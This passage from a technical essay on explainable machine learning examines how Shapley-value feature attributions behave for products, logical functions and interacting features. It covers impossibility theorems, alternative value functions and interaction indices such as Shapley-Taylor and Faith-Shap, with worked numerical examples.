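To see why, suppose each feature is added at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. If feature $i$ is added at time $t$, each other feature $j$ has already been added with probability $t$, so its factor averages $(1-t)b_j+tu_j$. Because the times are independent, the average of the product of these factors is the product of their averages. Adding feature $i$ changes its own factor from $b_i$ to $u_i$, and the integral averages the resulting change in the full product over $t$.

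With two factors, the integral is $(b_j+u_j)/2$, which gives the earlier formula. If all the absent factors are zero, the integrand is $t^{d-1}$ times the other factors. The integral of $t^{d-1}$ is $1/d$, which gives the equal split.

The input (10, 1, 0.5) gets quite different scores with a baseline of (1, 1, 1). The first feature gets 9 × 0.75 = 6.75, the second gets 0, and the third gets −0.5 × 5.5 = −2.75, which add up to 5 − 1 = 4. The signs make sense because the first feature multiplied the output by ten, the second left it unchanged, and the third halved it. But the second feature scores zero only because it is at its baseline value, and raising it by 1 would still double the output.

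When the factors are the inputs themselves, the bracketed terms move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Their product is the model's slope in feature $i$ at each point on the line, so the score is the distance the feature has moved times the average slope. Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, uses the same calculation, so the two methods agree for a product. The effect of a small change to the actual input, however, depends on the slope at the end of the line. With a baseline of zero, that slope is $d$ times the average, which is why the slopes recovered earlier were a third of their true size.

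*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) contains an example in which one factor is shifted:

$$f(x)=-4.23\,x_1x_2x_4x_5x_6(x_7-0.63)x_8$$

At an input of all ones, a baseline of zeros gives $x_7$ a score of −0.6043 and the other six active features −0.1601 each. The scores differ because the factor containing $x_7$ is −0.63 at the baseline, while the other factors are zero. If the baseline for $x_7$ were 0.63, every factor would be zero there, and all seven features would get about −0.224. The paper treats the scores from the zero baseline as incorrect. That conclusion requires a reason to represent an absent $x_7$ by 0.63 instead of 0, because both sets of scores correctly divide the change in the model's output from their own baseline.

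### AND and XOR

Logical functions of yes-or-no inputs are closely related to products. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, AND is the product of its inputs. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2.

Merrick and Taly use AND in an imaginary system that recommends hiring a furniture mover only if the applicant is male and good at lifting. Of the applicants, 10 percent are women who are not good lifters, 40 percent are men who are not, and 50 percent are men who are. For a man who is a good lifter, the recommendation depends equally on both features, and losing either one would change it from yes to no. But the scores depend heavily on which cases stand in for absent features:

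| What stands in for absent features | Score for being male | Score for lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional averages | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Applicants from the data | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All combinations equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The second row is the interventional version, which we can reconstruct by comparing the man with one applicant at a time. If we compare him with a woman who is not a good lifter, the two features share the credit equally. If we compare him with a man who is not a good lifter, lifting gets all the credit. If we compare him with another man who is a good lifter, neither feature gets any. Being male therefore gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and lifting gets 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45. The low score for being male correctly reflects how this man differs from the other applicants, most of whom are also men, but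 it is badly misleading as evidence about discrimination, because the system would never recommend a woman.

XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It becomes a product if one writes the inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, because $z_1z_2$ is then −1 exactly when the inputs differ:

$$\text{XOR}=\frac{1-z_1z_2}{2}$$

If the inputs are independent fair coin flips, $z_1$ and $z_2$ average zero, and Kumar and colleagues' argument applies exactly. The average output is 1/2. Each feature gets +1/4 when the inputs differ and the output is 1, and −1/4 when they are the same and the output is 0. A feature's value alone therefore doesn't determine the sign of its score, although flipping either input always reverses the output.

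With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores for XOR are even less helpful to someone who wants to change the output. At (1, 1), the output is 0, as it is at the baseline, and both features get a score of zero. But setting just one of them to 0 would change the output to 1.

### Models that contain products

Mohammadi and colleagues list several common kinds of model with a product structure. Some of these models give a product directly, but only for a particular output:

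| Model | Output that is a product | Factor for one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with a logarithmic link, often used for counts and costs | Expected count or cost | $e^{\beta_jx_j}$ |
| Logistic regression | Odds of the outcome | $e^{\beta_jx_j}$ |
| Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier | Odds of belonging to a class | How much more common the feature's value is in that class than in the other |
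| Cox model, used for survival times | Risk relative to a reference level | $e^{\beta_jx_j}$ |

Two other kinds of model are weighted sums of products. A product-kernel model compares the input with each training case by multiplying one similarity per feature. In a decision tree, an input reaches a leaf only if it passes every test on the path to it, so each leaf works like AND. If a leaf tests three features and the baseline fails all three tests, Shapley values split the leaf's contribution equally among them.

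The result for centred inputs doesn't carry over directly to the models in the table, because their factors are always positive and so cannot average zero. Suppose two features multiply a patient's relative risk by 2 and by 3, compared with a baseline of 1. Their scores are 1 × 4/2 = 2 and 2 × 3/2 = 3, which add up to the increase from 1 to 6. The stronger factor gets the higher score, but the scores become closer in relative terms as the factors grow. Factors of 10 and 100 get scores of 454.5 and 544.5, or about 45 and 55 percent of the increase, although one factor is ten times the other. On a logarithmic scale, the effects of the factors add up.

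Mohammadi and colleagues developed their formula to compute such scores faster. The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most $d-1$, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method, integrates it exactly by evaluating it at about $d/2$ points. Fewer points are enough if a small error is acceptable, and the method calculates a sufficient number in advance. They tested it on a Cox model with 396,065 features, trained on data from brain-tumour patients. The exact calculation used 198,033 points and took about 311 seconds per explanation on a graphics processor. With an allowed error of one millionth per feature, the calculation used 41 to 53 points and took 0.36 seconds.

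This removes a serious practical obstacle for these models, but it doesn't affect Kumar and colleagues' objection. An exact method, however fast, still gives each input 5/3 for the centred product at (10, 1, 0.5). *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, for other functions, exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction and nonzero for one that is irrelevant. Here a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. The paper's examples therefore show that Shapley values measure something other than this kind of relevance, even when they are computed exactly.

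### What the equal shares explain

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that equal shares are a correct answer to the question of why the model predicted $f(x)$ rather than the average. Kumar and colleagues themselves describe this reading of the scores. Merrick and Taly recommend it, citing psychology research which found that people usually explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one.

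For the centred product at (10, 1, 0.5), the task is to explain why the output is 5 rather than 0. Setting any one input back to zero would remove the entire 5, so there is no reason to credit one feature more than another. The intuition that 10 must have contributed more than 0.5 probably comes from comparing both factors with 1. If 1 is the relevant comparison, it should be the baseline, and the scores are then 6.75, 0 and −2.75.

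*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) defends equal credit for AND on similar grounds, arguing that if the features are independent and have the same distribution, none should get more credit than another. It criticises an older method that follows an input down a decision tree and credits each feature with the change in the expected output at its split. For example, if a tree computes AND for three fair coin flips and all three come up 1, the expected output rises from 1/8 to 1/4, then to 1/2, then to 1. The older method gives the features unequal credit of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 only because of the order in which the tree tests them. The Shapley value averages over all orders and gives each feature 7/24.

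Splitting the joint part equally is also useful for explaining past changes. In *Explaining the "Why"*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use Shapley values to explain changes in business measures, including products and ratios. They require the contributions to add up to the total change, so they have to divide the interaction among the inputs. Suppose a shop goes from 100 customers who spend 20 euros each to 120 customers who spend 30 euros each. Its revenue rises by 1,600 euros. The extra customers would have added 400 euros at the old spending level, and the extra spending would have added 1,000 euros with the old number of customers. The remaining 200 euros exist only because both rose. Splitting them equally attributes 500 euros to the extra customers and 1,100 to the extra spending. This is a reasonable account of the past increase, but it doesn't predict how much revenue another customer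 would add.

Sarpong and Commey use the two-input product to argue that attributions can disagree without either being wrong. At (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives the features 1/2 each, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives them 0 and 1. In the second case only the second feature has changed, so it rightly gets all the credit. They consider dependence on the baseline a fault only if researchers don't report their baseline or if they present their scores as the only correct ones. They also found published work that mistakenly claims that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's score.

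One of Kumar and colleagues' two objections to reading the scores as contrasts is that the average prediction may not correspond to any real case. For example, XOR's average output for fair coin flips is 1/2, but its output is always 0 or 1. Using a single real baseline avoids this problem, but someone has to choose it.

Their other objection is that people prefer some causes to others, while the Shapley value spreads credit over all of them. They quote an example from Tim Miller's 2019 review of research on explanation, in which beetles grow long wings if the temperature is right and they have at least one of two mutations. Miller uses it to illustrate Peter Lipton's argument that people prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. If a beetle has both mutations, only the temperature is necessary, so people would name it as the cause. This example is weaker than they suggest, because the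 Shapley value also gives most of the credit to the necessary cause. With a baseline in which all three conditions are absent, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6.

The reply is harder to sustain when users don't know what kind of model they have. Developers promote Shapley values as "model-agnostic", meaning they work for any model. Kumar and colleagues point out that this doesn't hold for the interventional reading, which uses the scores to judge the effects of changes. If a feature scores 5/3, returning it to its baseline would lower the prediction by 5/3 in a sum, but by 5 in the product of three centred inputs. The score is a correct answer to the contrastive question in both cases, but users can't tell from the score alone which effect to expect.

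## Theorems on the limits of one score per feature

Researchers have proved limits on what one score per feature can convey that are more general than the example of equal scores for a product of inputs. A defender of Shapley values could dismiss that example as a special case, because a product is an extreme function. Some of the general limits hold even for fully separable models, so they don't support the criticism about separability.

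### Guessing the effect of a small change

Suppose someone uses a feature's attribution for one input to predict how the output would change if that feature moved a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many kinds of model, the prediction is not guaranteed to be better than a guess.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom. It is linear, in the sense used here, if each feature in a fully separable model gets the attribution it would get in a model made of its own term alone. This is weaker than Shapley's additivity axiom, which applies to all games. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with an interventional value function have both properties. In a fully separable model, any method with both properties must give each feature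 the same score as the Shapley formula, which is the value of the feature's own term minus that term's average.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously over an interval wider than the small range the person asks about, and the background data must include some values in that interval but outside the small range. Second, the set of possible models must contain every function that consists of two linear pieces outside the small range and, inside it, behaves in one of the two ways the person wants to tell apart, such as rising or falling. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

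Whatever rule the person then uses to turn the attribution into a decision,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

If the two hypotheses are "rising" and "falling", specificity is the chance of accepting "rising" when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when "falling" is true. Each is the lowest such chance across the possible models. Tossing a coin gives one half for each, and no test based on the attribution guarantees a better combination.

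A model with one feature shows why. Let the input be 0 and the baseline 3, and suppose the question is whether the output rises or falls between −1 and 1. One model rises with a slope of 1 until it reaches the value 1 at $x=1$, then falls in a straight line to 0 at $x=3$. A second model is the negative of the first. Both output 0 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so the feature scores 0 in both, although one model rises between −1 and 1 and the other falls. Changing the slope between 1 and 3 can give either model any score. For a score of 5, the output at the baseline must be −5, which requires a slope of −3 in the rising model and −2 in the falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues use the same kind of function in their general proof.

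These counterexamples are sums of single-feature functions, so the result does not depend on interactions. It arises because the score depends on the output at a distant reference point, while the question is about outputs near the input. The theorem also assumes that the person sees attributions for only one input. At $x=0.5$ the rising model gives a score of 0.5 and the falling model gives −0.5, so comparing scores at two inputs would distinguish the models.

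People do read single scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer drug trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, so it leaves open how often scores mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied the one-feature models $ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. If $x^n$ averages between 1/2 and 1 in the background data, the score has a different sign from the slope in more than a quarter of the models. (The calculation also needs $x$ itself to average zero.)

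They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. In almost every test, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding the features the output was sensitive to. The gradient, which is the model's slope at the input, did much better on some of the five tabular data sets. On the three image data sets, all methods were about as good as guessing.

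Their remedy is to state the question exactly and then run the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the question is whether it stays at zero over a range of length $\delta$ or reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere. They give a test that uses $n$ random queries, never raises a false alarm, and detects the change with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

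The method works because a function with limited slope needs some minimum distance to reach $\varepsilon$ and return to zero, so random queries eventually land in that stretch. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. In one example, checking ten pixels of a watermark with a detection rate above 90 percent took roughly 20,000 queries. The method can also only be used to check a specific question, whereas users usually want attributions as a general summary.

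### Errors that no set of scores avoids

A result by You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, does depend on interactions. It applies to any set of single-feature scores $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_d$, whether or not they are Shapley values. If the scores describe the model well, then setting the features in a set $S$ to zero should lower the output by the sum of their scores. The deletion error is the amount by which this prediction is wrong:

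$$\Bigl|f(x)-f(x\text{ without }S)-\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\Bigr|$$

The insertion error is the corresponding error when one starts from all zeros and switches on the features in $S$. For a fully separable function, some choice of scores makes both errors zero for every set of features.

In a product of $d$ inputs that are all 1, deleting one or more features lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each feature's score would therefore have to be 1, and so would the sum of any two scores, which is impossible. You et al. express the smallest possible total error over all sets as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and obtain a lower bound from its dual. They solve it for 2 to 20 features and, from a curve fitted to the results, conjecture that this minimum error grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.94 for each added feature.

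For the product, one can calculate the minimum exactly. The total error is a convex function of the scores and stays the same if features trade places, so some best set of scores gives every feature the same number. Minimising over that number gives

$$\binom{d}{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1$$

With 20 features this is 184,755, close to the fitted curve's value of about 185,000. The growth is exponential, with a factor that approaches 2.

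However, the number of possible deletions also doubles with each added feature. Averaged over all deletions, the smallest possible error falls from 0.33 with two features to 0.18 with twenty, so the exponential growth does not mean that the best scores get worse for a typical deletion. By contrast, the average deletion error of Shapley values for a product rises from 0.33 with two features towards 0.5 as more are added.

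The scores that do best at deletion do badly at insertion. For three inputs, the total errors are:

| Score for each input of $x_1x_2x_3$ | Total deletion error | Total insertion error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1/3 (Shapley value) | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 5 |

Scores of zero give the smallest error for insertion because the product stays at zero until all three inputs are present, but they imply that no feature matters. Scores of 1/2 give the smallest error for deletion, but they add up to 1.5 although the output only rose from 0 to 1. The Shapley values have the smallest combined error of any set of scores, but their average error is still 3/7 per deletion.

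You et al. also consider a sum of two products that share some inputs, and conjecture that its total insertion error grows exponentially. The conjecture is weaker evidence against single-feature scores. For example, with 18 features and 12 in each product, giving every feature a score of zero produces a total error of only 128 across 262,144 possible insertions, because almost no insertion completes a product.

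Scores for groups avoid all of these errors. A group's score counts in an insertion only if all its members are present, and in a deletion if at least one member is missing. For the product, a single group of all $d$ features with a score of 1 is exactly right for every insertion and deletion. You et al. prove that a polynomial needs at most one group for each distinct set of inputs that appears together in a term. The groups may overlap. Group scores work because dividends describe a game completely, but a full list of dividends can be very long. For a product, the exact explanation is one number for all the inputs together, which gives no information about any individual input.

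The errors that You et al. describe come from interactions in the function. You et al. attribute them to correlated features, but their theorems involve no data distribution. A curve with one bend is enough for the theorem of Bilodeau et al., as the example with the baseline at 3 shows, although You et al. believe that theorem needed complex functions and contrast those with their own simple ones.

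### An irrelevant feature with the highest score

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva searched small Boolean functions, which have only yes-or-no inputs and outputs, for cases where Shapley values conflict with a logical notion of relevance. Under this notion, a set of features is sufficient if its values guarantee the prediction, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

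One of the examples in Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, is a classifier with four inputs. It outputs 1 if $x_4=1$ and exactly one of the other three inputs is 0:

| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | Output if $x_4=0$ | Output if $x_4=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 0 or 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

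At the input (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0, and it remains 0 as long as the first three inputs stay at 1, whatever $x_4$ is. If any one of these three is free to change, the output can become 1. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {1, 2, 3}, and the fourth feature is irrelevant.

To calculate its Shapley value, assume that all 16 inputs are equally likely, so a coalition's value is the average output over the rows that agree with its known features:

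| How many of $x_1,x_2,x_3$ are known | Value without $x_4$ | Value with $x_4$ | Contribution of $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, $x_4$ is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three of the others, so its score is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. All four scores add up to −3/16, the output of 0 minus the average output. The other three features therefore get about −0.12 each, so the irrelevant feature, $x_4$, has the largest score in absolute value.

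The score makes sense as an answer to the contrastive question. The expected output doubles from 3/16 to 3/8 once we know that $x_4=1$, so this value counted against a prediction of 0. But someone who used the scores to decide which feature to change would start with $x_4$, the only one of the four whose change would not affect the output.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for every number of features from four up. They construct each one from a function in which exactly one of the first $n-1$ inputs must be 0, and use the last input as a switch. It is less clear how common such conflicts are. Their lower bounds on the number of affected functions are at most about the square root of the number of Boolean functions with the same number of features. That is a tiny share, but the true number may be much higher.

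In classifiers with two outputs, these conflicts can occur only when features interact. A fully separable function that depends on two inputs has at least three different outputs, so a separable classifier can use only one feature. With numerical outputs, however, scores and relevance can disagree even in a linear model. In the linear rent model, a flat at exactly the average distance gets a distance score of zero, but one cannot guarantee its predicted rent without fixing the distance.

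### Changing the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, conclude that the value function is at fault and that the Shapley formula can stay. Their main proposal gives a coalition the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing } x_S \text{ guarantees the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

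For numerical outputs, predictions within a chosen tolerance count as the same. In the four-input classifier, a coalition is sufficient exactly when it contains the first three features. Those three features get 1/3 each, and the fourth gets 0.

With this value function, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1 and contributions cannot cancel. A feature contributes 1 to at least one set if and only if it belongs to a minimal sufficient set. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) had instead replaced the Shapley value with other indices, such as the Deegan–Packel index, which use only the minimal sufficient sets.

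Létoffé and colleagues prove that calculating scores with this guarantee is NP-hard even for some logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly. They also tested a value function that is faster to compute, the probability that the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees, the standard SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, while the version modified to use this function never did. But the faster function doesn't guarantee correct rankings. For the four-input classifier at (1, 1, 1, 1), it only swaps the roles of outputs 0 and 1, so the exact scores change sign and the irrelevant feature's score is still the largest in magnitude.

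Neither version helps much with products. At the input (10, 1, 0.5), the product of three centred inputs is 5, and one can guarantee this output only by fixing all three. The sufficiency-based scores are therefore 1/3 each, instead of 5/3. They are still equal, and they no longer depend on the size of the prediction, so an output of 500 would give the same scores. Létoffé and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the scores do not depend on how one numbers the classes, but ignoring the size makes little sense for a model that predicts an amount.

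The new value function helps in one case. If the input is (10, 0, 0.5), the product is 0 and the ordinary scores are all zero. Fixing the second input at 0 guarantees this output, so the new scores are 0, 1 and 0, which correctly identify the second input as the reason.

For linear models, the change can make the scores much less informative. With zero tolerance, both the area and the distance are needed to guarantee the flat's rent, so each gets 1/2, whereas their ordinary Shapley values were 120 and 40 euros.

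### Two games and their sum

Li and colleagues blame the linearity axiom instead. By their measure of a ranking, which is the total of the coalition's values as players join from the highest score to the lowest, the Shapley order is always the best one for an additive game. Their pair of four-player games, in which the Shapley ranking fails only for the sum, has these scores:

| Game | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Total for the Shapley order |
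|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −3.67 | −0.33 | 2 | 10 (highest possible) |
| B | 5.25 | 0.42 | −2.42 | −3.25 | 9 (highest possible) |
| A + B | 0.25 | −3.25 | −2.75 | −1.25 | −30 (lowest possible) |

In games A and B, the Shapley order puts players 1 and 4 at opposite ends, so they are together only once everyone has joined. Adding the scores puts these two players in the first two places, but as a pair they are worth −16 in the combined game, less than any other coalition. The best order is 4, 2, 1, 3, with a total of 0.

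The alternative that Li and colleagues offer also starts from an additive approximation, but measures its errors differently. It chooses a constant $b$ and scores $\beta_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}\Bigl|v(S)-b-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Bigr|^p$$

for some $p$ greater than 1. With $p=2$ the result is the Banzhaf value, which is linear. With any other $p$ and more than two players, the rule is nonlinear. In the limiting case $p=\infty$, it minimises the largest single error, and if several solutions are equally good, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared scores. All these rules treat interchangeable players equally, and a player who adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount. The scores need not add up to the value of the full coalition, so efficiency goes as well as linearity.

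Li and colleagues compared rankings on models made of five decision trees for each of 12 data sets. The best nonlinear method beat the best of 11 linear ones on ten data sets, sometimes by a wide margin and sometimes barely. These winners were chosen after the fact, but the rule with $p=5$ alone still beat the best linear method on eight data sets, so the gain in ranking is probably real. However, it is a gain on only one measure, and we can't tell from a good order for adding features what happens when one of them changes.

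For the centred product at (10, 1, 0.5), the nonlinear rules again give three equal scores. With $p=\infty$ each score is exactly 5/3, the Shapley value.

### Which failures come from interactions

The result of Bilodeau and colleagues applies even to the rules proposed by Li and colleagues, who say that this result also relies on linearity. A fully separable model gives an additive game, which these rules fit without error, so they return the same scores as the Shapley formula. The rising and falling curves therefore still get the same scores. The sufficiency-based value function does not distinguish them either, because it gives the only active feature a score of 1 in both models. Both approaches fail because they use one number, calculated from a distant reference, to answer a question about small changes.

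The errors that You and colleagues measure come only from interactions. Scores can match every insertion only if the game is additive, whichever rule produced them. Of all these results, this one supports the separability criticism most directly.

The conflict with logical relevance comes from the value function, since Létoffé and colleagues remove the conflict while keeping both the Shapley formula and the interactions. The misranking in the sum of two games requires both interactions and linearity. If both games were additive, their sum would be too, and the Shapley order would be the best one.

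Both repairs still give the three inputs of the centred product equal scores at (10, 1, 0.5), because the inputs remain interchangeable and the repairs keep the symmetry axiom.

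## Giving credit to interactions as well as to features

In $x_1+2x_2x_3$, the second and third features produce 2 together and nothing alone, and the Shapley value must split that 2 between them. One alternative keeps the same game but gives a score to the pair as well as to each feature. Game theorists call a rule that assigns such scores an interaction index. The analyst chooses the size of the largest sets that get a score, which is called the order of the explanation. At order two, every feature and every pair gets a score.

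The dividends already give a number to every nonempty set of features, but $d$ features have $2^d-1$ such sets. An explanation that covers only sets up to a chosen size is shorter, but it needs a rule for distributing the dividends of larger sets. The main indices differ in that rule.

### Measuring an interaction

All of these indices use the discrete derivative. For two players $i$ and $j$, and a coalition $T$ that contains neither of them, it is

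$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

This is the amount by which the presence of $i$ raises the marginal contribution of $j$. For Ana and Ben, with nobody else present, it is the 20 that they can earn only together. A negative value means that the two players partly duplicate each other. For a larger set $S$, one takes the derivative for one player after another, which gives an alternating sum:

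$$\Delta_Sv(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L)$$

If $T$ is empty, this is the dividend of $S$. Otherwise it also includes the dividends of larger sets that the members of $T$ help to complete, according to an identity that Gevaert and Saeys use:

$$\Delta_Sv(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}d(S\cup L)$$

For the model $x_1x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the derivative for the first two features is 0 when $x_3$ is absent and 1 when it is present. An interaction index has to combine these two values into one score.

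The Shapley interaction index averages them. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, started from linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, which many interaction indices satisfy, and added a recursive axiom to extend the Shapley value. For a pair, the recursive axiom says that the interaction between $i$ and $j$ is the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always present, minus its Shapley value when $j$ is always absent. The resulting index is

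$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{t!\,(n-t-s)!}{(n-s+1)!}\,\Delta_Sv(T)$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the sizes of $S$ and $T$. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe the weights as the result of a random process. One fuses the members of $S$ into a single player, lets all the players join in random order, and takes the derivative at the coalition that the fused player finds on arrival. In $x_1x_2x_3$, the third feature arrives before the fused pair half of the time, so each pair scores 1/2.

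For a single feature, the index is the ordinary Shapley value, and the Shapley values already add up to the full value of the game. In $x_1x_2x_3$, the three single scores of 1/3 add up to 1, and the three pair scores add another 3/2, so the index violates efficiency. Dhamdhere and colleagues calculate that for a product of $n$ inputs the pair scores alone add up to $n/2$, although the product is worth only 1.

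### Three ways to restore efficiency

Three newer indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, and their scores for all sets up to the chosen order add up to the full value. All three equal the Shapley value at order one, but at higher orders these four axioms no longer determine the scores, so each index needs a further requirement.

Bordt and von Luxburg proposed *n-Shapley values*, where $n$ is the order. Sets of the largest allowed size keep their Shapley interaction index, and smaller sets get a correction. At order two, the score of a single feature is

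$$\Phi_i=\phi_i-\frac12\sum_{j\ne i}I(\{i,j\})$$

so each feature gives up half of every pair score in which it takes part. At higher orders, the corrections use the Bernoulli numbers 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on, which are the coefficients that make the total come out right.

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the *Shapley–Taylor index*, which gives each set smaller than the chosen order only its own dividend. The dividend of a set larger than the order is split equally among that set's subsets whose size equals the order. At order two, for example, a dividend that belongs to four features is split among their six pairs. Under the interaction distribution axiom, the extra requirement behind this rule, a pure interaction among many features must not give credit to sets smaller than the order.

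*Faith-Shap*, from Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extends the view of Shapley values as the best additive fit to a game. It fits scores $\beta_T$ for all sets up to order $k$ by minimising

$$\sum_{\emptyset\ne S\subsetneq N}w(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;1\le|T|\le k}\beta_T\Bigr)^2$$

with the same weights as before and the condition that the scores add up to $v(N)$. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other index of this regression type satisfies all four axioms. They consider the recursive and interaction distribution axioms less natural than Shapley's own, but their requirement that the scores solve a regression is also an addition to the four axioms.

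The table shows the scores at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. Sets that it does not mention score zero.

| Index | $x_1+2x_2x_3$, order two and full order | $x_1x_2x_3$, order two | $x_1x_2x_3$, full order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1 for each feature, 2 for {2, 3} | 1/3 for each feature, 1/2 for each pair | the same, plus 1 for {1, 2, 3} |
| n-Shapley values | 1 for $x_1$, 2 for {2, 3} | −1/6 for each feature, 1/2 for each pair | 1 for {1, 2, 3} |
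| Shapley–Taylor | 1 for $x_1$, 2 for {2, 3} | 0 for each feature, 1/3 for each pair | 1 for {1, 2, 3} |
| Faith-Shap | 1 for $x_1$, 2 for {2, 3} | −1/6 for each feature, 1/2 for each pair | 1 for {1, 2, 3} |

The three efficient indices give the terms of $x_1+2x_2x_3$, so they distinguish this model from $x_1+x_2+x_3$, which has the same Shapley values. They also show that returning $x_2$ to zero would lower the output by 2.

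For $x_1x_2x_3$, an order of two is too low, and the indices disagree. The score of −1/6 looks odd because no feature ever lowers the output in this game. It is a correction: the pair scores of 1/2 add up to 3/2, which is 1/2 too much, and the single scores take that excess back. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to such negative scores. In their example, $x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$, one would expect each feature to score 1, but the corrected score is $1-c/6$, which is negative if $c$ is greater than 6. (Their paper has $1-c/3$, apparently a slip in the arithmetic.)

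The negative scores give a better fit. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the sum of squared errors over the six coalitions between the empty and the full one is 5/3 for the Shapley values, 1/3 for Shapley–Taylor at order two, and 1/6 for Faith-Shap. The extra scores also improve predictions of how far the output falls when one feature returns to zero. The true fall is 1. The Shapley value gives 1/3, while adding up all the scores that involve the feature gives 2/3 with Shapley–Taylor and 5/6 with Faith-Shap.

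With three features, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap always agree at order two, but with four they can differ. For a product of four inputs, n-Shapley values give −1/4 to each feature and 1/3 to each pair, while Faith-Shap gives −1/5 and 3/10. For all three efficient indices, though, splitting every set's score equally among its members gives back each feature's ordinary Shapley value.

At full order, there are no larger sets left to account for, so all three indices return the dividends. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this for n-Shapley values, and Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, describe it as an endpoint that these indices share. Such an explanation keeps all the information about the game, but with ten features it contains 1,023 numbers.

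### Which models an order recovers

A generalised additive model (GAM) is traditionally a sum of curves, one per feature. Statisticians often add terms for pairs of features, and Bordt and von Luxburg extend this to groups of any size. They call a model a GAM of order $n$ if it is a sum of functions that each use at most $n$ features. They prove that for such a model, n-Shapley values, the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap of order $n$ all give the same scores, which are the values of the model's components at the given input. The theorem requires an interventional value function or independent features.

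This is because such a model has no dividends above order $n$. Take a set $S$ of more than $n$ features. Every component of the model leaves out at least one member of $S$, and adding that member to a coalition does not change the component. The component's values therefore cancel in pairs in the alternating sum for the dividend of $S$, so the dividend is zero. The three indices differ only in how they distribute dividends above that order, so they agree for this model.

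This condition differs from separability because the components may share features. The chain $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_4$ is non-separable, but an explanation of order two recovers it exactly. The function $x_1x_2x_3+x_4x_5x_6$ is partially separable but needs an explanation of order three. For anyone willing to read scores for pairs, the size of the largest interaction therefore matters more than whether the model splits into separate groups.

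The recovered components depend on the baseline, as in the rent example. A model can therefore have more than one correct set of components, and two exact explanations of the same prediction can give different scores.

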